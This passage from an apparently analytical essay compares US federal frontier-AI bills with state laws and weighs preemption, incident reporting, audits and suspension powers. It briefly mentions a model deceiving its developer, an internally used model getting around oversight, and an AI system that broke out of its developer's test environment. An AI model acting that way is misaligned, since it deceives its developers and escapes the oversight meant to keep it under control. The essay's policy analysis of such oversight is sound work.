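Oddly, section 9 does not list rules on how developers train, secure or release models. Read literally, it would stop New York from demanding faster incident reports but not from reviving its abandoned ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A developer could argue that section 9 protects state rules on AI use only if they impose no training or release duties on developers, which suggests that Congress wanted to keep states out of those areas too. A court might also find that a state release ban obstructed the federal system.

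If the literal reading prevailed, Congress would have capped disclosure duties but not product duties, which is nearly the opposite of what the economic case for uniform rules supports.

### The Senate draft and a federal floor

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed stronger federal powers. Developers of the most advanced models would have a *duty of care*, a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

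None of the three state laws gives officials such a power. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but nobody outside the talks could tell which ones because the text had not been published. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

In November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs, with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline that would take a different approach to the states by setting a federal floor. Deemed-compliance clauses would be most useful under this plan because developers would owe duties to both the federal and state governments.

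### What the federal drafts took from the states

Much of the text of the House proposals came from the state laws. Bullock found that the June draft copied some transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Both list ten topics a safety framework must cover, in nearly the same order, from the use of national and international standards to the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Both require developers to disclose the same basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

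The later FRONTIER Act follows the state laws more closely than the June draft did. Like those laws, it treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident, which the June draft did not. It also adds a register of large developers, similar to the ownership filings in New York and Illinois.

| Provision | First of the three states to enact it | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
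| Published safety framework | California | Yes | Yes, with federal minimum requirements |
| Register of large developers | New York | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | Illinois | Yes, by licensed auditors | Yes, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |
| Whistleblower protection | California | Yes, for reports of federal violations | No |
| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None | No | Yes |

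The table overstates Illinois's influence on the audit provisions. Other states were already considering licensed auditors, and Virginia had enacted a law in 2026 to study the idea. The June draft also drew on federal bills. For example, DLA Piper traces the draft's text establishing CAISI in law to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act.

Critics disagreed about the June draft's whistleblower section, which the FRONTIER Act dropped. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it the draft's best-thought-out provision, because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign away their rights. Bullock calls the lack of effective protection a serious defect. The section would have protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

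Both judgments can be right, because the section covered many people but few kinds of disclosure. Dropping the section would probably not end the protections in California and Illinois, because whistleblowing is not one of the three subjects that states would be barred from regulating. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

### Whether the state laws moved Congress

Borrowed text shows that the states influenced what the bills contain. It does not show that they caused anyone to write a bill.

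The June draft is dated June 2, days after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that the timing was "probably not a coincidence". The Illinois vote may have influenced when the sponsors released their draft, but it can hardly explain why they wrote it, since Bullock describes the text as the product of months of negotiation.

The two lead sponsors also had different motives. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill preempting state laws, which fits the idea of defensive preemption. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, moved her to act.

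State laws gave Obernolte a reason to want a federal statute and gave the drafters a model to copy, but they do not seem to have been enough on their own to secure a Democratic partner. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, yet he found a partner only after the Mythos announcement, which seems to have prompted the partnership.

Security concerns also explain the biggest addition to the July bill. On June 12, eight days after Roll Call reported on the draft, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objected that officials had improvised, using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process.

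The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding of danger. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground in any other way. No state law contains anything similar. The limits look like a response to the June episode.

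Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited another incident, in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's test environment the week the sponsors introduced the bill. Unlike the state laws, the bill would make loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt.

State laws shaped the wording of the House proposals on frontier AI, while alarm about particular models seems to have brought the sponsors together. This suggests the reverse of DeShazo and Freeman's view that states affect the timing of federal laws more than their content. The Senate draft, which includes a duty of care and a power to block releases, draws less on the enacted state laws. Congress has passed none of these proposals, so the states have so far influenced bills rather than federal law.

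### What the sponsors wanted

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, collects the sponsors' reasons for backing the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte wanted "clear rules of the road" for developers and continued American leadership in AI. Trahan wanted public confidence in the most powerful models and "a single, clear national standard". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill would spare smaller companies.

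Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, supported it as an imperfect first step that could pass. Of these reasons, only the wish for a single standard requires Congress to stop states from asking for more.

Some state officials also want Congress to act, but they do not necessarily want a federal law that bars stricter state rules. Governor Pritzker called for similar federal legislation but did not say whether Illinois should keep its own rules afterward.

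### The arguments over preemption

The best argument for a national law is that only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to manage AI's effects on national security. Bullock, who makes this argument, says those effects may be very serious within ten years, and possibly within two. Bullock concludes that Congress should start now because building a competent regulator takes years.

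Frazier's Cato Institute paper goes further and treats the Constitution as a limit on fragmented state rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that AI companies have a more practical reason to want preemption, since it would spare them a patchwork of regulations.

The capacity argument is a good reason to create a federal regulator but a weaker reason to stop states from regulating, because Commerce Department officials could gain the same expertise under a federal floor. The stronger defense of preemption is the political one that Obernolte and others may refuse to vote for federal safety duties without it, and that a national system with a ceiling could protect people better than three state laws alone.

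Some critics think the state template is too weak to apply to the whole country. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework but sets no minimum quality. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms. He believes this satisfies the law and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

A federal law that merely copied SB 53 would spread that weakness nationwide, and if it also barred stricter state laws, no state could correct it. Both House proposals try to avoid this by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements, but that works only if officials are willing to set them. In July 2026 Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

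Bullock concluded that the June draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because of its broad preemption. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress blocked state laws in exchange for federal rules suited to 2026, those rules might stay in place while the models became far more dangerous.

Bullock also criticized people who rejected the draft outright. The Democratic House AI Commission had complained that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". He asked which existing bill did so, and warned that without a statute the executive branch would keep handling dangerous models case by case.

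The dispute does not strictly follow party lines. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", while Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported it. Activists on both the left and the right have asked for strong state laws.

The ban in the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the one Bullock judged in June, which answers much of his objection. But it is permanent, which makes his concern about freezing the rules more serious for the three subjects it covers. Delaying the ban until the federal duties begin would reduce the gap at the start, and ending it if Congress does not renew those duties would reduce the risk of outdated rules later.

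### Whether federal bills use the states' yielding clauses

The preemption sections of the June draft and the FRONTIER Act do not mention the states' yielding clauses. Both texts would displace state rules whether or not a state agency found the federal standard equivalent, so neither relies on those clauses.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on "new substantive obligations" could still leave a deemed-compliance clause with some legal value. "New" could mean passed after the federal act, which would spare all three existing state laws, but Trahan's summary counts strongly against that reading because it lists those laws as targets of the ban. "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties, in which case a state could enforce a rule that required nothing more than federal law.

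On that second reading, if California had designated the federal reporting rule and a developer had chosen to follow it, the developer would have no extra incident-reporting duties to California. The state could then argue that its law imposed no new obligation, though it could still seek penalties if the developer missed a federal deadline. The argument would fail for a developer that had not chosen the federal route and still faced the state's own rule. A court might also give weight to the sponsors' summary and reject the argument altogether.

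Both House texts instead offer states a role in the federal system. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, which would give New York roughly the prompt knowledge of reports to federal officials that its own clause requires. They could also sue developers that broke the federal rules for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, but states could not tighten those rules.

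### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

Unpassed bills expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again and the committees would have to start over. Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule and Cruz will lose control of its Commerce Committee, so Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote.

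This should help supporters of a federal floor, but not enough for them to pass one alone. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, so a federal law will probably need Republican votes. Many Republicans will want preemption in return. Democrats are split, since Trahan and Peters have accepted a ceiling on some subjects while Jacobs has proposed a floor.

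If Congress passed a ceiling in 2027, it would displace rules then in effect in New York and Illinois as well as in California.
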